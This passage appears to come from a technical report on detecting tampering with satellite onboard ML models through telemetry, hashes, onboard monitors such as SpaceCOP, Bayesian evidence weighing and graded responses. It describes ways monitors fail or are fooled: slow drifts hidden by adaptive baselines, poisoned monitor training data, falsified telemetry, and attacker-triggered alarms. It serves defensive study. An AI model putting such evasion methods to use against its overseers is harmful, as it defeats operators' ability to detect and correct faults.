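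Comparing satellites is more informative if they run the same model. If one random bit flips in each of two satellites' copies of a 5-megabyte model, the chance that it is the same bit is 1 in 40 million. A match therefore nearly rules out independent radiation faults, but a faulty update sent to both satellites would also produce one without an attack. Tampering is still possible without a match, because an intruder may have altered only one satellite. A solar storm can damage models on many satellites within hours, but the altered bits should differ between satellites.

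## What is recorded, what reaches the ground and whether it can be trusted

Operators can use an anomaly signal only if the satellite measures it, stores the value and sends it to the ground. Data can be lost at any step. Data that arrives may also be false, because an intruder or a fault can affect the software that produces the telemetry.

### How measurements get lost

Flight software usually stores more than it sends. NASA's *F´ Flight Software* describes a logger that first puts events into circular buffers, where new entries overwrite old ones, and then filters them for transmission. A warning about a slow inference could therefore be stored on the satellite but overwritten before anyone on the ground saw it. LeoDOS's *Event Services* explains that such filters exist because frequent events can overwhelm the downlink. If a failing model produced 500 identical warnings, operators might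 receive only the first few.

A lack of messages is also hard to interpret. *ESCAPADE telemetry*, an independent decoding of signals from two Mars orbiters, found that the spacecraft transmitted log messages only when they had generated some. Weak signals and a technical problem lasting almost two hours also left gaps in the recording. An hour without log messages could therefore mean that the spacecraft generated none or that the recording missed them. Operators can tell the difference if each message has a sequence number, because a jump from 412 to 415 shows that two messages are missing.

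The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) recommends storing as much telemetry as possible but sending down only part of it. AFRL's *Command & Data Handling* (2025) also suggests averaging, binning and compression to reduce the data volume. For inference times, binning into a histogram is better than averaging, because an average hides the few slow inferences.

### A minimum record

For a cloud filter with three classes and eight colour bands, a useful record of one inference fits into 80 bytes:

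| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Running number | 2 | Reveals missing records |
| Time | 8 | Links the result to the command log and the orbit |
| First part of the combined hash | 8 | Identifies the weights, settings and compiled file |
| Image number, with the mean and spread of each band | 36 | Reveals dark, frozen or wrongly scaled images |
| Chosen class | 1 | Shows the mix of outputs |
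| Three raw scores | 12 | Give the confidence and reveal scale errors |
| Duration of four processing stages | 8 | Locates a delay |
| Temperature and power | 4 | Help to explain a delay |
| Operating mode | 1 | Selects the right baseline |

Time stamps alone may not put the records in order. The Aerospace Corporation's *Not knowing that you were attacked, or attack was attempted* lists security requirements for spacecraft logs, including time stamps with a granularity of 1.5 seconds. A filter that takes 60 milliseconds could run 25 times in that period. The requirements also specify that the time stamps come from internal clocks, so a clock error would affect every record's time stamp but not the running numbers.

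A daily record can summarise all the inferences in histograms. A satellite might keep one confidence histogram for each class, one for latency and one for temperature, each with ten two-byte counts. These would take 100 bytes for each combination of region and operating mode, or 2 kilobytes for 20 combinations. The daily record should also contain the full hash and the numbers of images taken and inferences run, since a difference between the two could reveal skipped images.

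Operators also need some of the raw images to check whether the answers were correct. If the satellite keeps ten of its 1,000 daily images at random and a fault affects 200, the sample has about an 89% chance of containing at least one affected image. If the fault affects only five, the chance is 5%. The satellite should therefore keep images that triggered an alarm as well as a random sample.

### A data budget

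Suppose the satellite has five ten-minute contacts a day at 50 megabits per second, enough to send 18.75 gigabytes. It takes 1,000 images a day, each about 200 megabytes before compression:

| Data sent each day | Size | Share of the downlink | What operators can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raw images | 201 GB | 1,074% | Every answer |
| One raw image | 201 MB | 1.1% | One inference, by repeating it exactly |
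| 50 reduced images | 4 MB | 0.02% | Whether the filter recognised these scenes correctly |
| 1,000 inference records | 80 kB | 0.0004% | Trends and single odd results |
| Daily histograms | 2 kB | 0.00001% | Trends |

The reduced images are 512 × 512 pixels in three colours and are compressed to a tenth of their size. People can usually recognise cloud in them, but an exact rerun of the model requires the raw image.

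This satellite can easily send every inference record, so it gains little from sending only histograms. But a model that processes 16,384 tiles per image would produce 1.3 gigabytes of records a day, or 7% of the downlink. With such a model, operators could receive histograms routinely and request the records of suspicious images. Histograms are also useful if the main radio fails. Over a backup link at 10 kilobits per second, the histograms would take 1.6 seconds and the 1,000 records about a minute, while one raw image would need almost 45 hours of contact time.

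Storage limits how far back an investigation can go. The Aerospace Corporation describes a black-box recorder for processor use, memory contents, commands and other data, and suggests that 30 days of records may be enough. Thirty days of inference records take up 2.4 megabytes, but saving ten raw images a day over the same period would take up 60 gigabytes. If operators discovered a poisoned model two months after its first strange output, a 30-day recorder would no longer hold the image that produced it.

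### What the logging guidelines cover

SPARTA links to the *Best Practice Guideline for Logging Events of Space Vehicle Sub-Systems*, published by Stephenson Stellar Corporation, which Aviation Week describes as a nonprofit that works on space and cybersecurity. According to SPARTA, the guideline maps the logging of spacecraft subsystems to attack techniques and covers the records that operators need to detect an attack. SPARTA's short description does not mention machine-learning models.

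Logging has to come first. The indicator UACE-5, for example, fires when the spacecraft's command counter rises without a matching action on the ground. Operators can apply it only if they have both the counter values and a complete list of ground commands.

The Aerospace Corporation also gives examples of telemetry that may reveal malicious activity, such as command counters, radio modes, the system clock and the watchdog timer, which detects a computer that has stopped responding. The list is not meant to be complete, and none of its entries describes a model, so operators of an onboard model have to add fields such as the model's hash and raw scores themselves. Under the requirements, operators who decide to leave out some monitoring must document the decision and have a responsible official accept the risk.

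Tinney and Bailey examined how much existing telemetry could support SPARTA's indicators. Their software identified 92,450 unique names in a master list of 436,230 telemetry fields and found 90,598 matches with the indicators. The software compared the meaning of names and descriptions, so a match does not prove that the field contains the data the indicator's rule needs. A single satellite has only a small fraction of these fields.

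### The case for monitoring on board

In 2026, the detection program that Tinney and Bailey had tested on a NASA simulator became available as open-source software under the name SpaceCOP. Bailey and Tinney (2026), in *SpaceCOP*, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON, give four reasons why monitoring only on the ground can miss an attack:

- The attack may happen between contacts. With five ten-minute contacts a day, the satellite is out of contact 96.5% of the time.
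- The satellite may never send the relevant data, such as a list of running programs.
- The ground system may itself be the source of the attack.
- The damage may happen faster than an operator can respond.

Better logging would partly solve the first two problems, because operators could examine stored records at the next contact, though too late to prevent damage that happens quickly. A compromised ground system is harder to deal with, since an intruder there could delete the satellite's alert as it arrived. The satellite would have to respond on its own or send the alert through a separate ground station.

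SpaceCOP monitors commands, files, storage space, memory, processor use, new processes and system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system). It could detect an altered model file or an extra process that slows inference. It does not monitor the model's mix of outputs or its confidence. The program stores its alerts on board until the satellite can send them, so they take up space that could hold other records.

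Bailey and Tinney recommend monitoring both on the ground and on board. Ground computers have more processing power and can compare several satellites over years, while an onboard program can use data that the satellite never sends. They also offer a closed-source version of SpaceCOP that runs in a separate environment. The open-source version runs as part of the flight software, so a fault in that software could disable both the model and its monitor.

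### Test results and costs

In 2025, Tinney and Bailey tested the simulated spacecraft with and without SpaceCOP and concluded that the program did not overwhelm the computer. The 2026 presentation repeats this conclusion but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The test is therefore evidence that SpaceCOP can run alongside flight software, but not that it reliably detects attacks.

Hendrix (2023) announced in *The University of Alabama in Huntsville demonstrates cybersecurity software* that another program, Small Satellite Defender, had begun performance tests in orbit on a Lockheed Martin CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. The University of Alabama in Huntsville planned to collect data for several more weeks, so the announcement included no results.

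Because the monitor shares a computer with the model, it can cause the slowdown it is meant to detect, so operators should record the latency baseline with the monitor running. The monitor can also raise false alarms. If 30 rules each run once a second, they make about 2.6 million checks a day. Even with a false-alarm probability of one in a million per check, operators would receive two or three false alarms daily.

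The monitor is also new software that an attacker could target. SpaceCOP uses a custom kernel module, which runs in the core of the operating system with extensive privileges. A flaw in this module could crash the computer or give an intruder control of it. If the monitor stopped, the absence of alerts could look like normal operation, so it should send numbered messages at regular intervals to show that it is still running.

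### False telemetry from inside the spacecraft

Onboard software can also send false data that passes the ground system's checks. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) describes a test of this on a simulated small satellite running NASA's cFS flight software. The researchers added a component representing a product from a compromised supplier. It behaved normally during integration tests but later disabled the real star tracker and sent false orientation data under the tracker's name.

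Operators would have seen nothing unusual on their screens. The false messages arrived once a second, as expected, with valid formats and time stamps. The status data showed the star tracker as switched on, and the ground software stored the false readings as genuine mission history.

The ground logs recorded only commands from the ground and telemetry from the satellite, so they did not contain the internal command that had disabled the star tracker. They also did not show which onboard program had produced each message. Vanlyssel and colleagues call this "forensic blindness" and conclude that neither live monitoring nor later analysis of the logs could separate the false readings from real ones.

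That conclusion is about where the messages came from. Their contents could still conflict with other measurements, as Hitomi's solar power and temperatures conflicted with its computed orientation. A large false rotation would be easier to detect this way than a small offset. Vanlyssel and colleagues did not measure how large an error must be to disrupt the spacecraft's control.

The experiment ran entirely in a simulator and involved only one sensor. It assumed an attacker with access to the supply chain and detailed knowledge of the satellite's telemetry. Vanlyssel and colleagues do not estimate how likely such access is, and report no publicly confirmed case of an onboard component falsifying telemetry in orbit.

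They propose several countermeasures but did not test them:

| Countermeasure | How it could help | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of messages between onboard programs | The satellite rejects readings from a program posing as the star tracker | False readings from a compromised star tracker |
| Onboard monitoring | It reports unusual message rates or commands | False messages sent at the normal rate |
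| Comparison with physical models or other sensors | It exposes implausible orientations | Errors smaller than normal uncertainty |
| Cyber-safe mode, which runs only trusted programs | It shuts down the added component | A compromised program on the trusted list |

Each measure requires computing power, energy or more complex software. For small satellites with little capacity, Vanlyssel and colleagues suggest doing detailed comparisons on the ground.

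The same problem affects telemetry about a model, because a program that can imitate the model's messages could report the expected hash. Operators can make simple replay harder by sending a random number r and requesting

H(r ‖ model file)

The satellite has to calculate a new hash for each r, so replaying a recorded answer does not work. A compromised program could still calculate the right answer from an unaltered copy of the model while the satellite used another copy for inference. Running a test image through the whole processing chain gives additional evidence about the model in use.

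Some measurements do not rely on the satellite's telemetry. Coggin, in *Space Cyber Immunity*, lists laser ranging, Doppler tracking and radio-frequency analysis. Ground stations can use the first two to check a reported orbit, but not the model's classifications. To check a cloud filter's classifications, operators could compare them with images from a weather satellite.

### When the monitor is a learned model

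SpaceCOP includes an early version of a learned monitor. Its autoencoders are neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. A common measure of the result is the average squared error:

e = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here d is the number of values, xᵢ is an original value and x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction. A network trained on normal data tends to reconstruct similar data well, so a high error suggests an anomaly. Bailey and Tinney train a separate autoencoder for each type of command or telemetry. For a reaction wheel, which turns the spacecraft by spinning faster or slower, the autoencoder can also indicate that torque was the unusual value.

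These networks learn in the laboratory from a "normal behavior script". Harmless manoeuvres that the script left out could cause false alarms during real operations. If the script contains a fault, the network may learn to treat it as normal. Data drift also causes false alarms as the spacecraft ages.

Bailey and Tinney therefore recommend adaptive baselines, which change over the mission. These reduce false alarms from ageing but can also hide a slowly developing fault. A simple adaptive baseline is

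bₜ = (1 − α)bₜ₋₁ + αxₜ

where xₜ is today's value and α sets how quickly the baseline changes. If the value rises by r each day, its distance from the previous day's baseline settles at r/α. Suppose inference latency starts at 60 milliseconds and rises by 0.1 milliseconds a day, with α = 0.05. The distance never exceeds 2 milliseconds, so an alarm with a limit of 5 would stay silent even after 200 days, when latency had reached 80. An alarm with a fixed baseline of 60 would go off on day 51.

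The adaptive alarm can also stop flagging a sudden change. If latency jumped from 60 to 80 milliseconds and stayed there, the alarm would go off at once but stop after 28 days, even though the fault was still present. SpaceCOP's time check in the 2025 test did not use machine learning, but it had a similar weakness because it used the previous clock reading as the expected time. If the check ran once a second, a clock that gained three extra seconds each time would stay within the five-second limit, even though it would be three hours ahead after an hour.

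The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) describes how poisoned training data can cause a monitor to classify an attacker's behaviour as normal, and how that monitor can then reach the spacecraft in a routine update. It recommends checking training data for unusual entries, keeping trusted versions of the data and the model, and repeating regression tests over time. For a monitor, these tests should include stored examples of faulty telemetry, so that operators notice if a new version misses a fault that the old one detected.

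Operators also need to protect the logs from which they build baselines and training data. One method links each record to all earlier ones:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

If the satellite sends the latest 32-byte value c at each contact, operators can later detect changes to any record that value covers. An intruder could still alter records added since the last contact and recalculate their hashes before the next one. Separate hardware that authenticates each record with a secret key would make this harder, but it would not ensure that the measurements were correct.

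Operators can also keep a frozen baseline, which the monitor cannot adjust, alongside the adaptive one and investigate when the two diverge. A planned update or an ageing component may justify a new frozen baseline, but operators should record the reason and keep the old one. Otherwise, a series of small authorised resets could hide the 20-millisecond slowdown, just as the adaptive baseline could.

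## How to tell a harmless cause from a fault or an attack

Routine operations, faults and attacks can all produce each of the five signals, so operators need checks that give different results for each cause. There is no published count of how often each cause occurs in orbit, so the choice of harmless causes in this table is a judgement about what operators should rule out first.

| Signal | Commonest harmless cause | Fault | Attack | Most informative check |
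|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected model version | An update that nobody logged | An interrupted upload, or an old copy that returns after a crash | A replaced or edited model file | Compare the file's hash with every known release |
| Changed mix of outputs | A new season or region | A dim camera or wrong brightness scaling | Poisoned training data | Have people label a random sample of images, including rejected ones |
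| Unusual confidence | Unfamiliar scenes | A wrong scale factor | An edited scale factor | Run a stored reference image and compare the raw scores |
| Slower inference | A scheduled program or a power-saving mode | Overheating or memory that fills up | A hidden process | Compare cycle counts and power readings |
| Disagreement between sensors | Measurements of different points or moments | A frozen or drifting sensor | A false signal or an altered image | Correct for time and position, then compare with a third, independent sensor |

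Few of these checks can identify the cause alone. A hash check, for example, will pass a poisoned model in a planned update and flag a contractor's harmless but unrecorded release. Operators therefore have to combine several pieces of evidence and consider how rare attacks are.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

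P(T | E) / P(N | E) = P(T) / P(N) × P(E | T) / P(E | N)

Here T means someone has tampered with the model, N means nobody has, and E is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds of tampering before the evidence arrived. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is with tampering than without it.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that someone has tampered with the model in 1 of every 10,000 satellite-weeks, and that an unexpected model version appears in 50% of those weeks but only 0.5% of the others. An unexpected version is then 100 times more likely with tampering, so seeing one raises the odds of tampering from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999, which is a probability of only about 1%. In a million satellite-weeks, about 50 unexpected versions would appear in weeks with tampering and about 5,000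 in weeks without it.

| Evidence | Satellite-weeks with tampering | Satellite-weeks without | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Unexpected version | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Unexpected version and a shift in outputs | 40 | 500 | 7% |
| Unexpected version and a hash that matches no known release | 45 | 50 | 47% |

The third row is correct only if the shift in outputs is independent evidence, meaning that it is eight times as likely with tampering as without, even among satellites that already have an unexpected version. But a harmless new version can change the outputs too. If 80% of version changes shifted the outputs, with or without tampering, the numbers would be 40 with tampering and 4,000 without, and the probability of tampering would stay at 1%.

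Operators can become far too confident that tampering has occurred if they treat related signals as independent. Retraining a model might change its mix of outputs, its confidence and its inference time all at once. An operator who counted these changes as three independent signals, each eight times as likely if there had been tampering, would calculate an 84% probability of tampering, although one unlogged update could explain all three.

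The hash is more useful because most harmless version changes lead to a known release. In the example, an unknown hash occurs in 90% of tampering cases and 1% of other cases, so it is 90 times as likely when there is tampering. A known hash lowers the probability of tampering to about 0.1%.

Suppose that, of the 50 harmless or faulty cases with an unknown hash, 30 are contractors' unrecorded releases, 15 are damaged uploads and 5 are bit flips. If the contractor confirms that the file is not its own, which rules out those 30 releases, 45 of the remaining 65 cases involve tampering, or 69%. If a comparison of the file's blocks then reveals a single flipped bit, the probability of tampering falls to 17%, assuming that this pattern appears in one of the 45 acts of tampering and all five bit flips.

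The result also depends heavily on the prior. With an unexpected version and an unknown hash, a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives 90% instead of 47%, and a prior of 1 in 100,000 gives 8%.

### What past incidents reveal about the prior

A limited search of the web and of preprints published since June 2025 found no documented attack on a machine-learning model in orbit, but researchers have demonstrated such attacks in simulation. Research Plus' *Protecting AI guided spacecraft from cyber threats*, for instance, describes a virtual spacecraft that uses a camera to navigate towards the satellite Jason-1 while researchers subtly alter the camera's images. Such experiments show that an attack could work, but not how often anyone attempts one.

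Even a complete record with no attacks would not rule out a fairly high attack rate. Suppose 100 satellites had each run a model for a year, and their operators would have noticed and reported any attack. Zero reports would still be consistent with a rate of three attacks per 100 satellite-years at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about one attack per 1,700 satellite-weeks, almost six times the prior in the example.

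Records of other attacks on space systems are too incomplete to fill the gap. Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data*, collected 108 real attacks from public sources. The reports omitted so many details that the team had to supply plausible steps, which produced 6,206 possible sequences, or about 57 per attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Space systems as targets and tools for cyberattacks* (2026) also gives a total of slightly more than a hundred attacks between 1957 and the early 2020s, but notes that other counts reach thousands a year. The totals depend on whether researchers include events such as jamming and eavesdropping.

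The cause of an incident can also remain uncertain. In 1998 the German-American X-ray satellite ROSAT turned its sensor towards the Sun and suffered permanent damage. Ear and colleagues report a confirmed intrusion at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which they say controlled the satellite, but they call it debatable whether an attack caused the turn. They still cite the case as evidence that cyberattacks can cause physical damage. That conclusion is too strong, because the satellite could have malfunctioned for an unrelated reason while an intruder was in the ground system.

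Human error has produced some of the same signs as an attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes how the crewed spacecraft Soyuz TM-5 flew in 1988 with an outdated program intended for an earlier mission. Its engines fired seven minutes late during the return to Earth, and the crew spent an extra day in orbit. The same year, controllers lost contact with the Mars probe Phobos 1 after an operator left one character out of a command, which switched off the thrusters that controlled the probe's orientation. Today, an outdated software version and an unplanned command would both match indicators in SPARTA's list.

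### A ranking of attacks on satellite models

Risk assessments also give numbers, but these are scores, not probabilities. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed. It covers five uses of machine learning from published studies, none of them an image filter: avoiding jamming, shaping radio beams, allocating beams and frequencies, detecting interference, and finding faults in telemetry.

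*FRAME* (2025) scores attacks by combining three things: the conditions an attack needs, the harm it could do and its success rate in published experiments. In one of its examples, an attacker infects many devices that communicate through a satellite. The attacker varies the devices' traffic, watches how the satellite assigns its radio beams, and gradually learns how to make it assign them badly. This attack scored 7.389.

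Shigol and colleagues added weights for conditions in space. The weight for ease of attack is 0.1 for the spacecraft's central systems, 0.4 for its payload, 0.7 for ground systems and 1.0 for user equipment. Other weights depend on the orbit and the type of operator. For example, a privately owned satellite receives 0.8 and a government one 0.2.

Data poisoning by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions, not its weights, ranked first, with an average score of 8.42 across four of the five cases. Evasion with adversarial examples averaged 7.99 across two cases. The two averages cover different sets of cases, which could partly explain the gap of 0.43. However, poisoning also scored higher within individual cases, for example by 9.35 to 8.87 for shaping radio beams and by 7.34 to 6.78 for avoiding jamming.

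Shigol and colleagues tried other weights for the orbits, and poisoning still ranked first. This shows that the ranking does not depend on the exact weights, but not that poisoning happens more often. They call their weights heuristic indicators for comparison, not measured probabilities, and want experts to help calibrate them. The success rates come from experiments in which researchers chose the target and the attacker's knowledge. The written conclusions also do not always match the scores. In their summary, they call jamming avoidance and telemetry fault detection especially vulnerable, yet these two cases had the lowest average scores for attacks on the correctness of results, 6.97 and 7.23.

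Operators can use such a ranking to decide which protections to build first. They can't use a score of 8.42 as a prior in Bayes' rule, because it isn't a probability.

### Using context

Because the prior probability of each cause is so uncertain, operators gain more from evidence that separates the possible causes. Much of this evidence is contextual information from outside the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that used such information to monitor machine learning. It stresses that many changes in data are harmless and that some failures cause no detectable change.

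One example is an online shop that predicts which customers will leave. When visits by younger users suddenly drop, the shop may have advertised to older customers, which requires no action; a competitor may have started a sale, which requires retraining the model; or a change in the database may have damaged the data, which requires a repair. The shop cannot distinguish these causes using visit statistics alone, but it can with the advertising calendar and the database's error log.

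In their survey, Leest and colleagues classify context by the part of the system it describes, the kind of information it contains and its format, and identify 20 recurring combinations. For example, ten studies used measurements of outside conditions such as the weather, and eight used data about the running model, such as its age or latency. The survey does not measure how many false alarms context prevents. Leest and colleagues also warn that engineers often keep this context in chat messages and private notes, where colleagues investigating an alarm may not find it.

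For a satellite, six kinds of context are especially useful:

| Context | Harmless cause or fault it can support | Attack it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Update schedule | A new version, or outputs that changed with it | A malicious file in a planned update |
| Location | More cloud over a rainy region | A backdoor trigger at one site |
| Season | A gradual change that also occurred last year | Slow poisoning that follows the season |
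| Operating mode | Different images or a higher computing load | A false report of the mode |
| Solar activity | Scattered bit flips and restarts | Tampering during a solar storm |
| Sister satellites | Weather, if all satellites change together | A poisoned update that all of them received |

Context can enter Bayes' rule as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 90% of harmless version changes happen during scheduled upload sessions, but only 10% of those caused by tampering do. An unexpected version outside a session would raise the probability of tampering in the earlier example from 1% to 8%, while one during a session would lower it to 0.1%. If attackers knew the schedule and used the same sessions, the timing would provide no evidence.

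Operators should also check whether the context explains the size of a change. Suppose the share of images labelled cloudy rises from 40% to 55% on satellite A and from 42% to 52% on its sister satellite B over the same region. The weather could explain the ten-point rise they share, but A's other five points need another explanation. The comparison works only if the satellites are similar enough, so Geng and colleagues propose checking the observation time, viewing conditions and model version before using another satellite's data.

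Comparing computer logs with physical measurements can also help separate faults from attacks. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that physical measurements alone cannot reliably do this for small power sources connected to the electricity grid. It combines the measurements with logs and with patterns based on engineers' knowledge. The paper does not test this method on spacecraft, but operators could apply the same reasoning when a processor runs hot by checking the log for unlisted programs.

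### Security anomalies in data from an ESA mission

An ESA project tested whether software could find traces of attacks in mission data. Its system, AISecMon, runs on the ground and monitors the spacecraft and its control systems, not the signals of an onboard model. In *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space*, Roberts, Franke and colleagues (2025) describe collecting telemetry, commands, schedules and control-centre logs from a real mission. They list space weather data as useful for recognising natural disturbances, but left it out of the tests.

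The real data contained no known attacks, so the team simulated some. They connected the mission's control software to a detailed spacecraft simulator and recorded normal operations and attacks. The attacks included password guessing, altered command schedules, jamming and commands from an unauthorised ground station. The first published results use only the control-centre logs. The team could not collect those logs for the same period as the other real data, so they could not train a detector to link a log message to its effect on telemetry.

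A language model turned each log message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar lists. The first detector sorted the messages into groups and looked for unusual sequences of groups. It raised many alarms on data without attacks, and in two attack tests most of its alarms fell outside the attack periods. Roberts and colleagues judged it impractical.

The second detector scored each message x by its distance from the nearest message xᵢ in a set of normal ones:

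s(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

With a suitable threshold, this score revealed some of the attacks, including examples of password guessing, jamming and altered commands. It caused few false alarms on normal data, but in scenarios with ground contacts, the scores jumped at the start of each contact. The team suggests adding harmless messages to the normal set whenever they cause a false alarm. If an operator added an attacker's message by mistake, the detector would not flag later copies of it.

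Roberts and colleagues do not report detection rates or false-alarm rates, and operators would need both to calculate a likelihood ratio. The planned scoring method could also overstate a detector's performance, because it counts any alarm during an attack period as a success. If a detector raised one false alarm an hour on average and an attack lasted half an hour, there would be a 39% chance of at least one false alarm being counted as a success.

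Published accuracy figures can be just as hard to use. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026) cites a detector with 95.3% accuracy on a development kit for ESA's small satellite OPS-SAT. If the detector caught 95.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of normal weeks, then with the prior of 1 attack in 10,000 satellite-weeks, a million satellite-weeks would produce about 95 real alarms and 47,000 false ones. Only about 0.2% of alarms would be real.

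The rates may also differ between spacecraft. *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems* (2026) warns that testing a detector on the satellite used to develop it does not directly measure how well it works on another. Consecutive measurements from one attack can also be nearly identical, which inflates the results if they appear in both the training and test data.

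### Graded responses

Operators do not have to wait until they are certain. They can start with cheap, reversible steps and take stronger ones as the evidence grows:

| Response | What it involves | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather more data | Save random and suspicious images and record more detail | Storage and downlink | New records may overwrite older evidence |
| Run reference inputs | Process known images and compare the results | A little computing time | A backdoor stays hidden without its trigger |
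| Limit the model's authority | Let the model run, but stop it from deleting images or moving the spacecraft | Less useful data or slower decisions | The substitute may be less accurate |
| Restore a known version | Load an earlier model and its settings | A pause and the loss of recent improvements | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Enter safe mode | Shut down everything that is not essential | Nearly all mission output | An attacker may want this result |

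Limiting a cloud filter's authority could mean that the satellite keeps every image and sends a random selection. For a docking model, it could mean holding the spacecraft at a safe distance while a laser measures the range. Shigol and colleagues recommend designing such substitutes in advance, as fixed rules or backup models. If a model is about to fire a thruster in the wrong direction, the satellite should limit the model's authority before it gathers data.

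Geng and colleagues developed this approach in Orbit-AWARE. The satellite starts saving extra images as soon as several signs suggest that the model has become unreliable, before anyone has confirmed a problem. This step is reversible because the satellite can delete the images later. An onboard AI agent investigates and proposes further steps. Fixed rules limit which steps it may take, how many resources they use and how long they last.

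The model also regains control in stages. People on the ground label the saved images, retrain the model and sign the new version. The new version first runs on board with limited control over the images or none. It gets full control only after passing further checks, and the satellite keeps the previous version in case the new one has problems.

The team tested these ideas only in an offline replay of 577 satellite images from a California wildfire, 130 of which showed major building damage. They arranged the images so that the model's ranking became steadily worse over 18 periods, and allowed each method to send 58 images. Orbit-AWARE delivered 40 images of major damage, 14.3% more than the 35 from the system with fixed rules. It started its protection in the third period, while the other system reacted only in the 17th. The original model with no protection delivered 32. A method that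 always reserved part of the downlink for randomly chosen images delivered only 28, so random images can displace valuable ones.

The replay simulated drift, not an attack. It also contained no long period of normal operation, so it does not show how often the protection would start needlessly.

The test also showed how hard it is to judge a replacement model. The satellite's simulated control system was set to reject any new model whose AUC on the labelled images was more than 0.05 below the old model's. It rejected the first candidate, whose AUC was 0.107 lower, but in a separate audit that candidate scored 0.651 and the old model 0.631. The labelled images were a selected and unusual group, as 33 of the 48 showed major damage, compared with less than a quarter of all the images. A later candidate passed and scored 0.696 in the audit.

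### Missed attacks and needless outages

The cost of a mistake determines how much evidence a response requires. A response is worthwhile on average if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of tampering, L is the loss that the response would prevent if tampering had occurred, and C is its cost. Suppose an altered cloud filter would waste 1,000 hours of observation before anyone noticed. Bypassing the filter during an investigation costs 10 hours, because cloudy images take up part of the downlink, and it prevents 950 hours of loss if the filter is altered. It is worthwhile above a probability of about 1%.

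Safe mode might use up 48 hours. If it were the only option and prevented the entire loss, it would be worthwhile at a probability above about 5%. But once operators have bypassed the filter, safe mode can prevent at most the remaining 50 hours of loss, so the required probability rises to 96%. An unknown hash, which gave a probability of 47% in the earlier example, would not justify it. For a model that controls thrusters, a much lower probability could be enough, because the whole spacecraft could be lost.

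The choice of alarm matters as much as the choice of response. In the example with a million satellite-weeks, operators who responded to every unexpected version would address 50 of the 100 acts of tampering but would also make 5,000 needless responses. If they responded only when the hash was also unknown, they would miss five more acts but avoid 4,950 needless responses. Neither rule would catch the 50 acts that left the reported version unchanged. Finding those would require other evidence, such as a random sample of rejected images.

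An attacker can also exploit the response to an anomaly. The Aerospace Corporation warns that someone who understands a spacecraft's fault handling may trigger safe mode or falsify telemetry so that ground operators take a harmful action. Some spacecraft relax their access checks in safe mode to make recovery easier, which could let an attacker send commands they would normally reject. Safe mode can also be dangerous without an attacker, as the loss of Hitomi showed.

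The recommended alternative is a cyber-safe mode, which loads trusted software from memory that nobody can modify and keeps authentication and encryption on. The Aerospace Corporation also requires spacecraft to try less drastic countermeasures first, and these must not interfere with normal fault handling.

An attacker can also provoke milder responses. If every alarm bypassed the cloud filter for 24 hours, an attacker could keep the filter off with one misleading image a day. Such an alarm may point to an attacker without showing that the model was altered, so restoring an older version would fix nothing and could bring back a known weakness.

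Operators can make alarms that an attacker triggers deliberately less effective by requiring two independent signs, such as an unknown hash and a failed reference test, before a disruptive response. They can also limit how often the satellite responds automatically. However, an attacker could use up the permitted responses with false alarms before starting the real attack, so the satellite should keep saving random images and recording hashes after it reaches the limit.

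Some decisions, such as where CogniSAT-6 should turn, leave no time for confirmation. Operators could authorise the satellite in advance to skip a suspicious turn and save the picture. If the alarm were false, the satellite would miss one observation. People could examine the evidence at the next contact before deciding whether to restore an older model.
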